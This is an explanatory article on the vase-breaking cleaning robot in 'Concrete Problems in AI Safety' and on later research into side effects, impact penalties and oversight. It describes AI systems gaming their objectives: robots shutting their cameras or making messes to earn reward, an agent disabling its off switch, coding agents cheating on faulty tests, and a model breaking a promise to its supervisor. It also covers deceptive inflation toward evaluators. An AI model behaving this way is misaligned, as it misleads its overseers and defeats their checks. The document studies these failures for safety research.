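# The cleaning robot and the broken vase in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

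## The office-cleaning robot and why it breaks the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, describes ways that machine learning systems can cause unintended harm. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman of OpenAI. Many of its examples involve an imaginary robot that cleans up messes in an office with ordinary cleaning tools. In the best known example, the robot knocks over a vase.

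*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls the broken vase an accident, meaning that a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only loosely specified, and built a system for it that produced harmful results the designer did not expect. The paper lists attacks on AI systems, and the use of AI to attack others, under security and abuse, and leaves them to other research. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), explains accident prevention more loosely, as getting AI systems to do what people actually want. A robot that never cleans anything would also fail that test, even though it hurts no one.

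When "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, much of the public discussion of AI accidents concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. The paper treats that discussion as too speculative to be of much use and looks for problems on which researchers could run experiments straight away. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described these problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". Amodei discussed the paper that August in a podcast conversation, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. He had found that the technical work on such failures was scattered and a lot of it was old, while writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were warning about machines smarter than humans. He wanted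 something between the two.

### What a reward function does

The cleaning robot is an agent, meaning a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. It senses the office, takes an action such as rolling forward or lowering the mop, which changes the office slightly, and then receives a number called the reward. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. A designer might write one that gives 1 point for each mess cleared and 0 for everything else. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error, making actions that led to more reward more likely in future. The goal is to maximize total reward over the whole run, so a well-trained robot will cross the building to fetch a mop, earning nothing on the way, if the mop lets it clear more messes afterwards.

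In plain reinforcement learning, the reward function defines the goal. The designer's real purpose, the office rules and the manager's expression have no effect on training unless they change the reward. Anything the function leaves out counts for zero, so a designer who simply didn't think about vases has given them no value, without meaning to. Amodei, in the conversation that Conn published, called machine learning systems "very literal minded" for this reason.

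The paper groups accidents, and its five research problems, by where the mistake lies. In the first group, the designer specifies the wrong objective, so even perfect learning from unlimited data would end in harm. This group includes negative side effects (harm to things the reward function omits) and reward hacking (getting high reward in a way that defeats its purpose). In the second, the designer has the right objective, or at least a person to ask, but frequent checks are impractical, so the robot must extrapolate from a few judgements. Keeping an agent to what people want under this constraint is the problem of scalable oversight. In the third, the objective is right but the robot learns badly, because the training data are too scarce or poorly chosen, or the model is too simple to capture the task. This group includes safe exploration (learning without disastrous experiments) and robustness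 to distributional shift (coping with conditions unlike those of training).

The broken vase is a negative side effect, so the mistake is in the objective. More training will not fix it, because training makes the robot better at earning reward, and here the robot earns more reward by breaking the vase.

### The argument, step by step

Amodei and colleagues tell the story twice. In the overview of their paper the robot knocks over the vase because it can clean faster by doing so. In the section on side effects the robot has to move a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in its path. The reasoning is the same, but the box version is easier to take apart, since it has one task with a clear end. It needs three premises:

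1. The reward depends only on the task, here the delivery of the box.
2. Breaking the vase gives an advantage in that task, however small.
3. The agent is good at finding the behaviour that earns the most reward.

The robot therefore breaks the vase. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says it "probably" will, which is fair, since real training does not always find the behaviour that earns the most reward. This can happen even if the robot accurately predicts the crash, the water and the shards, because none of them affects its reward.

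A small difference in reward can be enough to make the robot break the vase. In a made-up example that is not from the paper, the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for every step, a common way to make an agent hurry. The straight path, through the vase, takes 6 steps, and the path around it takes 8.

| Reward function and room | Straight through | Around |
|---|---|---|
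| As written, vase in the path | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| With a fine of 3 for breaking the vase | 10 − 6 − 3 = 1 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Same fine, but a lamp in the path instead | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

In the first row, the robot goes through the vase to gain 2 points. If the penalty per step is cut to a hundredth of a point, the totals become 9.94 and 9.92, and the robot still goes through it. The vase's value isn't counted in either total, so any advantage for the straight path is enough, even if the vase is a museum piece. The second premise matters because without a step penalty both paths earn 10 and the reward favours neither, so whether the vase survives depends on which habit the robot picked up in training. The third matters because a badly trained robot might never find the straight path, and would leave the vase intact only because it was incompetent.

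Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, but the robot's reward covers only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, so past a certain point, increasing one means reducing another. If the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from its reward must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded feature, and score higher.

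The paper that proves the theorem notes that a minimum need not be a disaster, and a vase can only break once, so the loss is limited. A further result gives conditions under which the robot's optimising eventually leaves the person worse off than any given level, and one of these conditions is that an omitted feature can fall far enough. But the proof also makes clear that when the task and the omitted feature do not compete, leaving the feature out of the reward gives the robot no reason to damage it.

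Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) ask in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* why a human given the same terms would behave differently. They imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across the room and does not mention vases. She walks around the vase anyway. On their account, law and custom add implied terms to her written contract. She expects that if she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or fire her, other people may hear about it, and she will feel ashamed. The first premise is therefore false of her, because her "reward" depends on more than boxes, while the robot has only the written terms.

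In their retelling, the robot trains in a room without obstacles, and the vase appears only later. The 2016 paper does not include this detail, and the argument does not depend on it. With the reward in the first row of the table, a robot could encounter the vase every day of its training and still learn, more reliably each time, to drive straight through it.

### "Just penalise the vase"

The obvious remedy, shown in the second row, is to fine the robot for breaking the vase. A fine of 3 makes the straight path worth 1 point and the detour 2, so the robot goes around. A fine under 2 would not change the robot's choice, but a designer can find that out by testing. Amodei and colleagues accept this, writing that a designer who is worried about the vase in advance can always penalise the robot for knocking it over.

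"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" answers with a fourth premise, that a large environment contains too many "vases" to list. The robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. In the third row of the table, a lamp replaces the vase, the fine does not apply, and the robot breaks the lamp for the same 2 points that led it to break the vase. If the lamp is added to the list, the same problem arises with the next unlisted object. The premise is about large and varied environments, though, and is weaker in small ones. A list of fines might work perfectly well for a robot arm in a fenced factory cell with a dozen known objects.

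*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says in a footnote that this seems related to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969 in work on describing actions in formal logic. McCarthy's abstract *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) defines it as the problem of "avoiding having to state what doesn't change when an action occurs". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a program with two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The two rules do not settle whether it is still blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The program needs two more rules, one stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and one stating that painting it doesn't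 change its position. A program with M actions and N properties generally needs almost M times N such rules, so one with 20 actions and 50 properties would need nearly a thousand.

A designer who wants to penalise every kind of breakage faces a similar list. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats side effects as a version of the frame problem because each action can have many effects, and nobody can practically penalise all the bad ones. The logicians needed a way to predict which facts stay the same after an action. The robot may have no trouble predicting what happens to the vase, but its reward doesn't specify which facts *ought* to stay the same. According to the encyclopedia, logicians have more or less solved their version by formalising a default assumption that an action leaves a property alone unless there is evidence to the contrary. That doesn't help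 here, because assuming the vase will stay whole unless something hits it doesn't give the robot a reason to avoid hitting it. The counterpart for rewards would be a default *preference* for leaving things alone, which researchers later tried to specify with impact penalties.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests looking for a general way to discourage side effects, because they look alike across very different tasks. A painting robot, a cleaning robot and a factory robot should all avoid knocking over furniture. Even if each designer is responsible for foreseeing the many side effects of a particular machine, as an engineer is for the many ways a bridge can fall down, designers could reuse a general solution and concentrate on describing the task itself. This shows that a general solution would be worth having, but not that one exists. The paper claims only that a general approach is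 worth trying, and adds that it would not replace extensive testing or a designer's careful thought about a particular machine.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield go further, arguing that a reward can have gaps without anyone having made a mistake. Designers cannot think of every circumstance, and covering the ones they do think of may not be worth the effort. Nobody yet knows how to turn some of what people care about into a working reward. Contracts have gaps for very similar reasons, even when both sides have good lawyers and money at stake. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, telling designers to be more careful will reduce the breakage but not eliminate it.

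### Why assume that side effects are bad?

A robot changes a room in many ways just by crossing it, such as warming the air, wearing the carpet and nudging a chair. Most of these side effects are harmless, and some may be welcome. Why, then, should a designer want to discourage side effects in general, when only the harmful ones cause trouble?

Amodei and colleagues argue that the present state of a room may reflect what people want, so a change that nobody asked for is, on average, more likely to make things worse than better. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this into an explicit inference. In its example, Alice has been walking about a room with a fragile, intact vase in the middle. Had she not cared about the vase, she would quite likely have broken it by now, so its condition is evidence that she does care. The carpet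 she walks on provides no such evidence, because it would look the same however she felt about it. The paper also explains that designers forget the vase because their wish for it to be unbroken is already satisfied, and people seldom think to ask for what they already have.

The inference has limits. In one test, the vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken but directly on the robot's, so it would have stayed whole whether she valued it or not. The program, which knew where Alice had started, gave the vase almost no weight, and the simulated robot broke it. A plainer limit is that the present state of the office includes the dirt the robot is there to clean. People have arranged some of what is in the room, and the rest has merely accumulated. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" allows for this, since it says that the status quo "may" reflect preferences and that side effects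 are bad "on average".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also concedes that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Its real concern is harm to other people's interests, and avoiding side effects is a stand-in for that. The stand-in can fail even for the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and that nobody might care about the vase. Then the robot should take the straight path, and the 3-point fine that sends it the long way round is a mistake. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. The room, the vase and the two paths are the same in both cases, so no fine fixed in advance can be right for both.

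## Attempts to make a robot spare the vase

Amodei and colleagues sketched several general ways of discouraging side effects and pointed out flaws in most of them. The most direct is an impact penalty, which reduces the reward according to how much the robot has changed its surroundings. The designer has to define what counts as a change.

The simplest measure of the robot's effect is the difference between the room now and the room when the robot started. This penalizes the robot for every change, no matter who caused it, so the robot can avoid a penalty by stopping people from moving their own chairs. A better comparison is with the room as it would be if the robot had stood still, which leaves out whatever people would have done anyway. But standing still is not always passive, such as when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The paper suggests that a known safe but clumsy routine might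 serve as the comparison instead. The result also depends on how the program describes the room, since a spinning fan can count as one unchanging object or as something that changes constantly.

Another proposal is to penalise the robot for being able to do damage. A designer might not want it to take a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. One existing measure of influence is empowerment, roughly how much information an agent's actions can carry into the future state of its surroundings. Empowerment is a poor measure of potential damage. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for at most one bit, because the agent can only press it or not, yet an agent has maximum empowerment if someone merely writes down everything it does. Penalising empowerment can also encourage the robot to break the vase, since this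 removes the option of breaking it later.

The paper discusses its other ideas more briefly. A robot might learn the penalty from many different tasks, work out the interests of the people around it, or act so that an onlooker can easily tell its goal. It might also be uncertain about its reward function and assume that random changes are usually bad. For a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggested a toy world with a simple goal and many vases that are rearranged for every run. Within two years, researchers at DeepMind were testing penalties in small grid worlds roughly like this.

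### Vases and omelettes

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the vase with an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, but the robot can go around the vase, and nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. A flat ban on irreversible actions would save the vase and rule out the omelette, so the paper puts a price on them instead. At each step the agent receives

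reward for the task − β × d(s; s′)

where s is the present state of the world, s′ is the baseline (the state to compare it with), d is the deviation between them, and β sets the price.

Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, counts the options that the robot has closed off. In its simplest form, the reachability R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can get from state s to state x and 0 if it can't. A discounted form shrinks with the length of the journey, so that with a discount of 0.99 a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all N states x:

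d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

A state that has become easier to reach contributes zero, so gains do not cancel losses.

Suppose the room with the box and the vase has ten states, and breaking the vase makes the five in which it is whole unreachable. The deviation is then 5/10, or 0.5. Going through the vase earned the robot 2 points more than going around, so if the penalty of β times the deviation is applied once, any β above 4 makes the robot go around. If an omelette earns 10 points and causes the same deviation, the robot will still make it while β is below 20. With β between 4 and 20, the robot spares the vase and breaks the eggs, although the designer has mentioned neither the vase nor the eggs. If the omelette earned only 1 point, β would have to be below 2 for the robot to make it, and no single value would get both tasks right.

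Victoria Krakovna and colleagues chose β for their 2018 experiments by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that scored best on a measure of what the designer wanted, which the agent never saw. A designer who had such a measure for a real office could use it as the reward. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna suggested starting with β so high that the robot does nothing, then lowering it until the robot starts to act. She called this ad hoc and warned that too large a step could skip the useful range. Idleness remains a risk of penalties in newer work. In *RLVP* (2026), when agents were trained on a penalty with no reward for the outcome, success fell to zero in every run.

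### The sushi, the rescued vase and the box

An impact penalty can also create bad behaviour that an ordinary agent would not show. Krakovna and colleagues built small worlds to expose it.

In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The robot has to reach a goal square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. If the robot is penalized for losing options relative to the starting state, it knocks the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating the sushi, which would remove options. The paper calls this interference. The robot has no such incentive if the baseline is what would have happened had it done nothing, because the customer eats the sushi in that case too.

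The do-nothing baseline causes a different problem when a belt is carrying a vase towards a fall and the robot earns 50 points for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the robot can be penalized for it at every step. To avoid the penalty, the robot collects its 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. They address it with the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays whole if the robot does nothing, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back.

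On its own, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. When a robot sets a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, the fall is already part of the baseline. The program therefore simulates what happens after the robot's action and what happens without it, with the robot idle from then on in both cases, and compares the results.

The choice of deviation measure also matters. An older measure, unreachability, depends only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline state. If it can't, the penalty is at its maximum, whether the robot has broken one vase or a hundred. In the test world, a box blocks the robot's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route leaves it where the robot can still move it. Neither route lets the robot restore the starting position exactly, so unreachability gives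 both the same penalty, and the robot takes the shorter one. Relative reachability penalizes pushing the box into the corner more heavily, because that makes more states unreachable.

Relative reachability has a milder form of the same weakness, though. If every vase in a room is either whole or broken, and all states count equally, the penalty is 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, so breaking an eleventh adds almost nothing.

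The experiments also included attainable utility, a measure that Alexander Turner and colleagues developed. It replaces the list of states with a list of arbitrary reward functions and compares how much of each reward the robot could still collect. The table lists each combination's failures in the three worlds.

| Deviation measure | Baseline: starting state | Baseline: robot does nothing throughout | Baseline: robot skips its latest action |
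|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Box | Box; also the belt vase if discounted | Box |
| Relative reachability | Sushi | Belt vase, unless undiscounted and counting only losses | None |
| Attainable utility | Sushi | Belt vase (mixed results when counting only losses) | None |

The unreachability penalty passes the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only by accident. The belt moves regardless of the robot's actions, so the robot can never restore the starting state and gets the maximum penalty whatever it does.

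In a further test, the robot could disable an off switch that would otherwise end its run early. With the do-nothing baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility prevented this only when they penalised gains as well as losses. However, penalising gains also discourages changes for the better.

Krakovna and colleagues did not present any of this as a full solution. The exact calculation covers every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grids, and they gave the program a perfect simulator of what would happen if it did nothing. The problem of the heavy box also remained, because doing nothing can itself cause harm. If a robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car brings no penalty when compared with that baseline.

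### Keeping the vase for later

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue that breaking the vase matters because somebody may want to use it later, perhaps to put flowers in it. They give the robot an extra reward for remaining able to carry out an unknown next task, with every possible goal state equally likely. On its own, this reward brings back the sushi problem, because some future task might involve the sushi. The robot therefore gets credit for a future task only if an imaginary robot that had done nothing could complete it too. In worlds without chance events, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability, so the paper mainly provides a justification for that existing penalty.

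In the 2020 paper's vase world, the vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, as in the original story, and there is no conveyor belt. An ordinary agent broke the vase in every run. An agent rewarded for being able to return to the starting state spared the vase but pushed the box into the corner. The future-task agent with the do-nothing comparison spared the vase, kept the box movable and left the sushi alone. On a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory, and the neural network that Krakovna and colleagues used as an approximation was less reliable. In the simple vase world, the network still broke the vase in about one run in eight.

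The 2020 paper also argues against the stepwise baseline, which had done so well two years earlier. A robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase indoors unless the robot shuts the door again. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door. After that, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so shutting the door doesn't reduce the penalty. If the baseline is instead a robot that never opened the door, leaving it open incurs a penalty.

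On AXRP, Krakovna said that this had changed her view of offsetting, since a robot *should* undo harm it has set in motion. She now attributed the problem with the belt vase largely to the reward, which the robot got for taking the vase off the belt, not for keeping it whole. In an early version of that world, the robot repeatedly took the vase off and put it back to collect more points. But she was not happy with any baseline. The longer a robot has been running, the less sense it makes to compare the world with one in which it never did anything.

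### Asking what the people in the room wanted

Penalties of this kind also discourage side effects that people would welcome. Shah and colleagues wanted a robot that could tell welcome side effects from unwelcome ones, so their program infers Alice's wishes from her unbroken vase. For each reward function that Alice might have, it calculates how likely she would have been to leave the room as the robot finds it. It then adds the best-fitting function to the reward that the designer wrote. The researchers compared this method with relative reachability and with a cruder penalty on any change in a list of features, in five small worlds.

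In the plain room with a vase in the middle, the robot spared the vase under all three methods. The second world added a toy train running around a track. With the crude penalty, the robot broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. With the other two methods, it left the train alone. In the third world, the designer specified no reward, but two apples lay in a basket near some trees. The inferring robot concluded that Alice wanted apples and picked more, while the robots with penalties picked none.

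The fourth world had a train that needed batteries. One of the two spare batteries was gone and the train was running, so the program inferred that Alice wanted it to keep running. When the designer's reward left out the train, only the robot that used this inference delivered a new battery, because both penalties counted using up a battery as damage. The program also wrongly inferred that Alice disliked batteries, but this mistake did no harm here.

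In the fifth world, the vase was far from Alice's route, and the inferring robot broke it. With either penalty, the robot spared the vase, because the penalties don't depend on where Alice walked. A penalty can protect an object even if nobody's behaviour has yet shown that it matters, but it won't make the robot do a favour nobody requested. The inference also depended on a hand-written list of features and complete knowledge of how each world worked, which the researchers called unrealistic.

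### From grid worlds to office software

Grid worlds are now part of the subject's history, but recent work still uses the same form of penalty. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, penalize an action by a multiple of its deviation from a cautious default, and raise or lower the multiple according to whether recent actions caused harm. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks low impact strictly above the task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh it. A robot with this ranking could not accept broken eggs for the sake of an omelette, unless its measure of impact already excused them.

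A penalty can still prevent some useful work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents built on language models could do favours for one another, some of which damaged the work of an absent team. A penalty on this damage cut the rate of harm among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

Other researchers measure side effects without using a general penalty. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 language models on 690 simulated office tasks. The worst model caused harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, on 44.3% of tasks, and the best, Claude Fable 5, did so on 1.9%. Models that finished more tasks generally did less damage. This is encouraging for mistakes like a misdirected email, which usually don't help with the task and should become rarer as models become more skilled.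 Greater skill may not stop the robot from breaking the vase, however, because breaking it helps the robot do its task.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines a side effect as any change that the user did not authorise, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings after a request to cancel one. In its test, eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The test's designers still had to list the permitted changes for every task, although such a list is shorter than a list of everything the robot must not break.

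### Can a penalty be neutral about human values?

Impact penalties appealed partly because they seemed to need no such list, and no theory of what people care about. Rohin Shah, the first author of the work on Alice's vase, argued that a penalty cannot be both neutral about human values and useful. A robot crossing a room shifts countless air molecules that it can never put back. A contributor to the 2019 discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* feared that a neutral measure would mostly measure such changes. Giving the robot coarser senses might help, but a robot that can't detect differences in the air may also miss a poisonous gas.

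In Stuart Armstrong's example, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water was ordinary, perhaps nobody minds, but if it was some special kind, somebody may mind a great deal. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what people want from the water. It also matters whose options the penalty protects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility and the future-task method preserve the agent's own options. A robot that locked the vase in a cupboard and kept the only key would keep nearly all of its own options.

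Krakovna told AXRP that she "pretty much" agreed with Shah, but she didn't think neutrality was very important. A designer can include human preferences through the description of the world, which might distinguish red vases from green ones and ignore the positions of molecules, or by giving more weight to the states that people care about. She raised the objection that if the robot has to learn preferences anyway, it might as well learn all of them and do without the penalty. She answered, though she wasn't certain, that having a separate part of the reward function for low impact would make the whole function easier for people to interpret.

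## The robot's other four failures

An impact penalty would not stop the cleaning robot from turning off its camera to avoid seeing messes. A robot that stands still with its camera off changes nothing in the office, so it incurs no penalty, and if its reward depends on how few messes it sees, it also earns the full reward. The robot broke the vase because its reward left vases out, whereas this reward covers messes but measures them badly, and the robot exploits the measurement. Amodei and colleagues call this reward hacking. They also use the robot to illustrate failures of oversight, exploration and adjustment to a new place.

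### Reward hacking

Which hack the robot uses depends on what it gets paid for.

| The robot earns reward for | How it can earn that reward without a cleaner office |
|---|---|
| Finding no messes | Shut its eyes, cover messes with something it can't see through, or hide from people who might tell it about new kinds of mess |
| Clearing messes | Make messes and clear them |
| Using up cleaning supplies | Pour bleach down the drain |

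Retellings sometimes mix these up. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) says that a robot "rewarded for not seeing any messes" might create messes to clean up, but creating messes would only lower that robot's reward.

When the robot closes its eyes to avoid seeing messes, it exploits a reward based on imperfect perception. The designer wants a clean office, but the robot's camera shows only part of it, and the designer has to build the reward from what the camera picks up. Suppose the robot loses 1 point a minute for every mess in view and starts with ten messes, each of which takes a minute to clear. If it cleans, it loses 10 points in the first minute, 9 in the second and so on, for a total of 55. If it closes its eyes immediately, it loses nothing.

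Amodei and colleagues note that a reward function built only from the robot's observations and actions can, in principle, match the true objective exactly. That function would have to keep counting a mess the robot saw at nine o'clock until there was evidence that somebody had cleaned it up. Such functions often depend on the past in complicated ways, which makes them too hard to use in practice.

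The robot that makes its own messes has a forerunner in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, where Russell and Norvig (1995) discuss how to score an agent that vacuums a dirty floor. One plausible score is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warn in a footnote that "you often get what you ask for", since a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. The designer wants to measure how clean the floor is, but that is harder than weighing dirt.

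*Rational Agents*, a set of lecture slides that uses a similar vacuum agent, advises scoring the environment instead of the agent, for example by taking off 50 points for every dirty room. The robot then loses points if it brings in dirt. But the score still depends on detecting dirt, and if the robot's own camera does this, the robot can avoid the penalty by shutting the camera off.

The bleach illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The robot normally uses bleach only to clean, so the more it uses, the more it has cleaned. Once the designer rewards it for using bleach, it has a reason to use bleach without cleaning, and the amount it uses no longer shows how much it has cleaned. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the original formulation, in which a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people rely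 on it to control something. The version in the 2016 paper is closer to Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, which Parker, Parsons and Azevedo quote in *Goodhart's Law* as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

One proposed remedy is to cap the reward. If the robot can earn at most 20 points a day for clearing messes, it gains nothing by making more messes after it reaches that limit. The cap has to apply to the whole day, since a cap on each minute would let the robot keep earning points by spilling and mopping all day. But a cap doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing messes, as Amodei and colleagues concede. With its eyes shut, the robot earns exactly what it would earn in a spotless office, so any cap low enough to take that reward away would also take it from a robot that had really cleaned the office.

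Such loopholes have turned out to be common. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of them, most experienced developers now expect reward functions to contain loopholes, and should distrust a new function even after extensive testing.

Automated tests serve the same role for AI coding agents as the camera does for the cleaning robot. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to use tricks, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the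 visible tests counted as accepted.

Cheating then spread. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching the cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the reviewed cheats still cheated. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

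Vaid used only programming tasks with a single faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models also weren't learning from a reward during the study. The robot shuts its eyes because training has favoured that behaviour, whereas these agents exploited a faulty test after training had ended, often because they had seen the exploit work for someone else.

### Scalable oversight

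A person who walked through the office and looked under things would notice most of these tricks, but that takes time. Amodei and colleagues imagine an objective such as how happy the user would be after examining the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody can do that after every training run, so the designer has to use a proxy that is quick to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

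In the example for scalable oversight, the robot can throw away a stray candy wrapper but should put a stray cellphone aside, because somebody probably owns it. In the conversation that Conn published, Amodei said the robot could reliably get this right by asking everyone about every object, but nobody would buy it, since its owner might as well do the cleaning. He wanted a robot that asks the first couple of times and then works out what its owner would keep. Some of these judgements are subtle, such as throwing away a ticket for yesterday's concert but keeping one for tomorrow's that may differ only in the date. Amodei was fairly optimistic that a cleaning robot could learn such things, and described the example as more of a parable about how subtle human preferences can be.

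The main remedy in the 2016 paper is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small share of its runs but must try to earn a high reward on all of them. The robot would get these visible rewards from a few detailed human evaluations. It would use them to learn which easily checked signals predict a good evaluation, and when those signals are misleading. It might discover that asking "is the room clean?" works well, and later that checking for visible dirt is easier and still useful. In one version the robot also chooses which runs a person should evaluate, so it could ask about the concert ticket but not the wrapper.

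The semi-supervised scheme changes what the robot gains by hiding a mess under the rug. Suppose the owner smiles whenever the office looks tidy, and a full inspection gives 10 points for a clean office and 2 for one with dirt under the rug. If the smile is the reward, hiding the dirt earns as much as removing it and takes less effort. Under the semi-supervised scheme, the smile is only evidence about the reward, and the robot can learn from a few inspections that a smile after it hides dirt goes with a score of 2. The robot therefore gains nothing by hiding dirt, and doing so ruins a signal it needs on days without an inspection.

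In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed training on the judgements of people who see only part of what an agent does. They compared the behaviour that looks best to these people with the behaviour that is best. They proved that when the two differ, the behaviour that looks best must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation makes people overrate the agent's work more than they otherwise would. Overjustification makes people underrate the work less, but makes the work itself worse.

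Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrated both in an interview (Filan 2024, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*) with the example of a child who has to clean the house. The child can sweep the debris under the couch, which is inflation. More frequent inspections would not help if his parents never looked there. Or he can carry his broom through the living room on every trip, even when it is out of his way, so that his parents see him working. This gives them a better picture of his efforts, but it slows the cleaning and interrupts their television programme.

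A robot might also learn to please the inspector. As long as the inspector rewards cleaning, nobody can tell this apart from a robot that learned to clean. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this tendency in language models, whose training relies on a grader, an automated process that scores their output. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. In one set, the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted the opposite, and in the other set the preferences were swapped. The measure is

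grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it − rate when the grader wants the opposite

If the documents had only made the behaviour more familiar, both copies should show it about equally often.

The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that left out the safety training that normally follows. On questions of coding style, the gap tended to widen as training went on. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish the task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from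 16 points to 78. The results cover only this one model, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others.

Højmark and colleagues call this tendency reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking. A model that skips every difficult test out of habit is hacking its reward without reasoning about the grader. A reward-seeking model may do honest work as long as it believes the grader rewards honesty. This is a problem for the semi-supervised scheme because a few good inspections could produce a robot that cleans properly only when it expects to be inspected.

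### Safe exploration

In the scenes so far, the robot could predict what its actions would do, but when it explores, it can't. It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The reward function may be faultless and take off a million points for a short circuit, but a robot that learns only by trial and error has to cause a short circuit before it learns about the penalty.

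Amodei and colleagues point out that common exploration methods do not take danger into account. With epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent picks a random action some fixed share of the time. If that share is 1%, a robot that takes 10,000 steps a day makes about 100 random moves a day. R-max treats untried actions as highly rewarding, so it would encourage a robot that has never touched an electrical outlet to touch one. These methods are fine in a video game, where the worst outcome is losing a life, but a robot helicopter that experiments with its propellers may crash and be destroyed.

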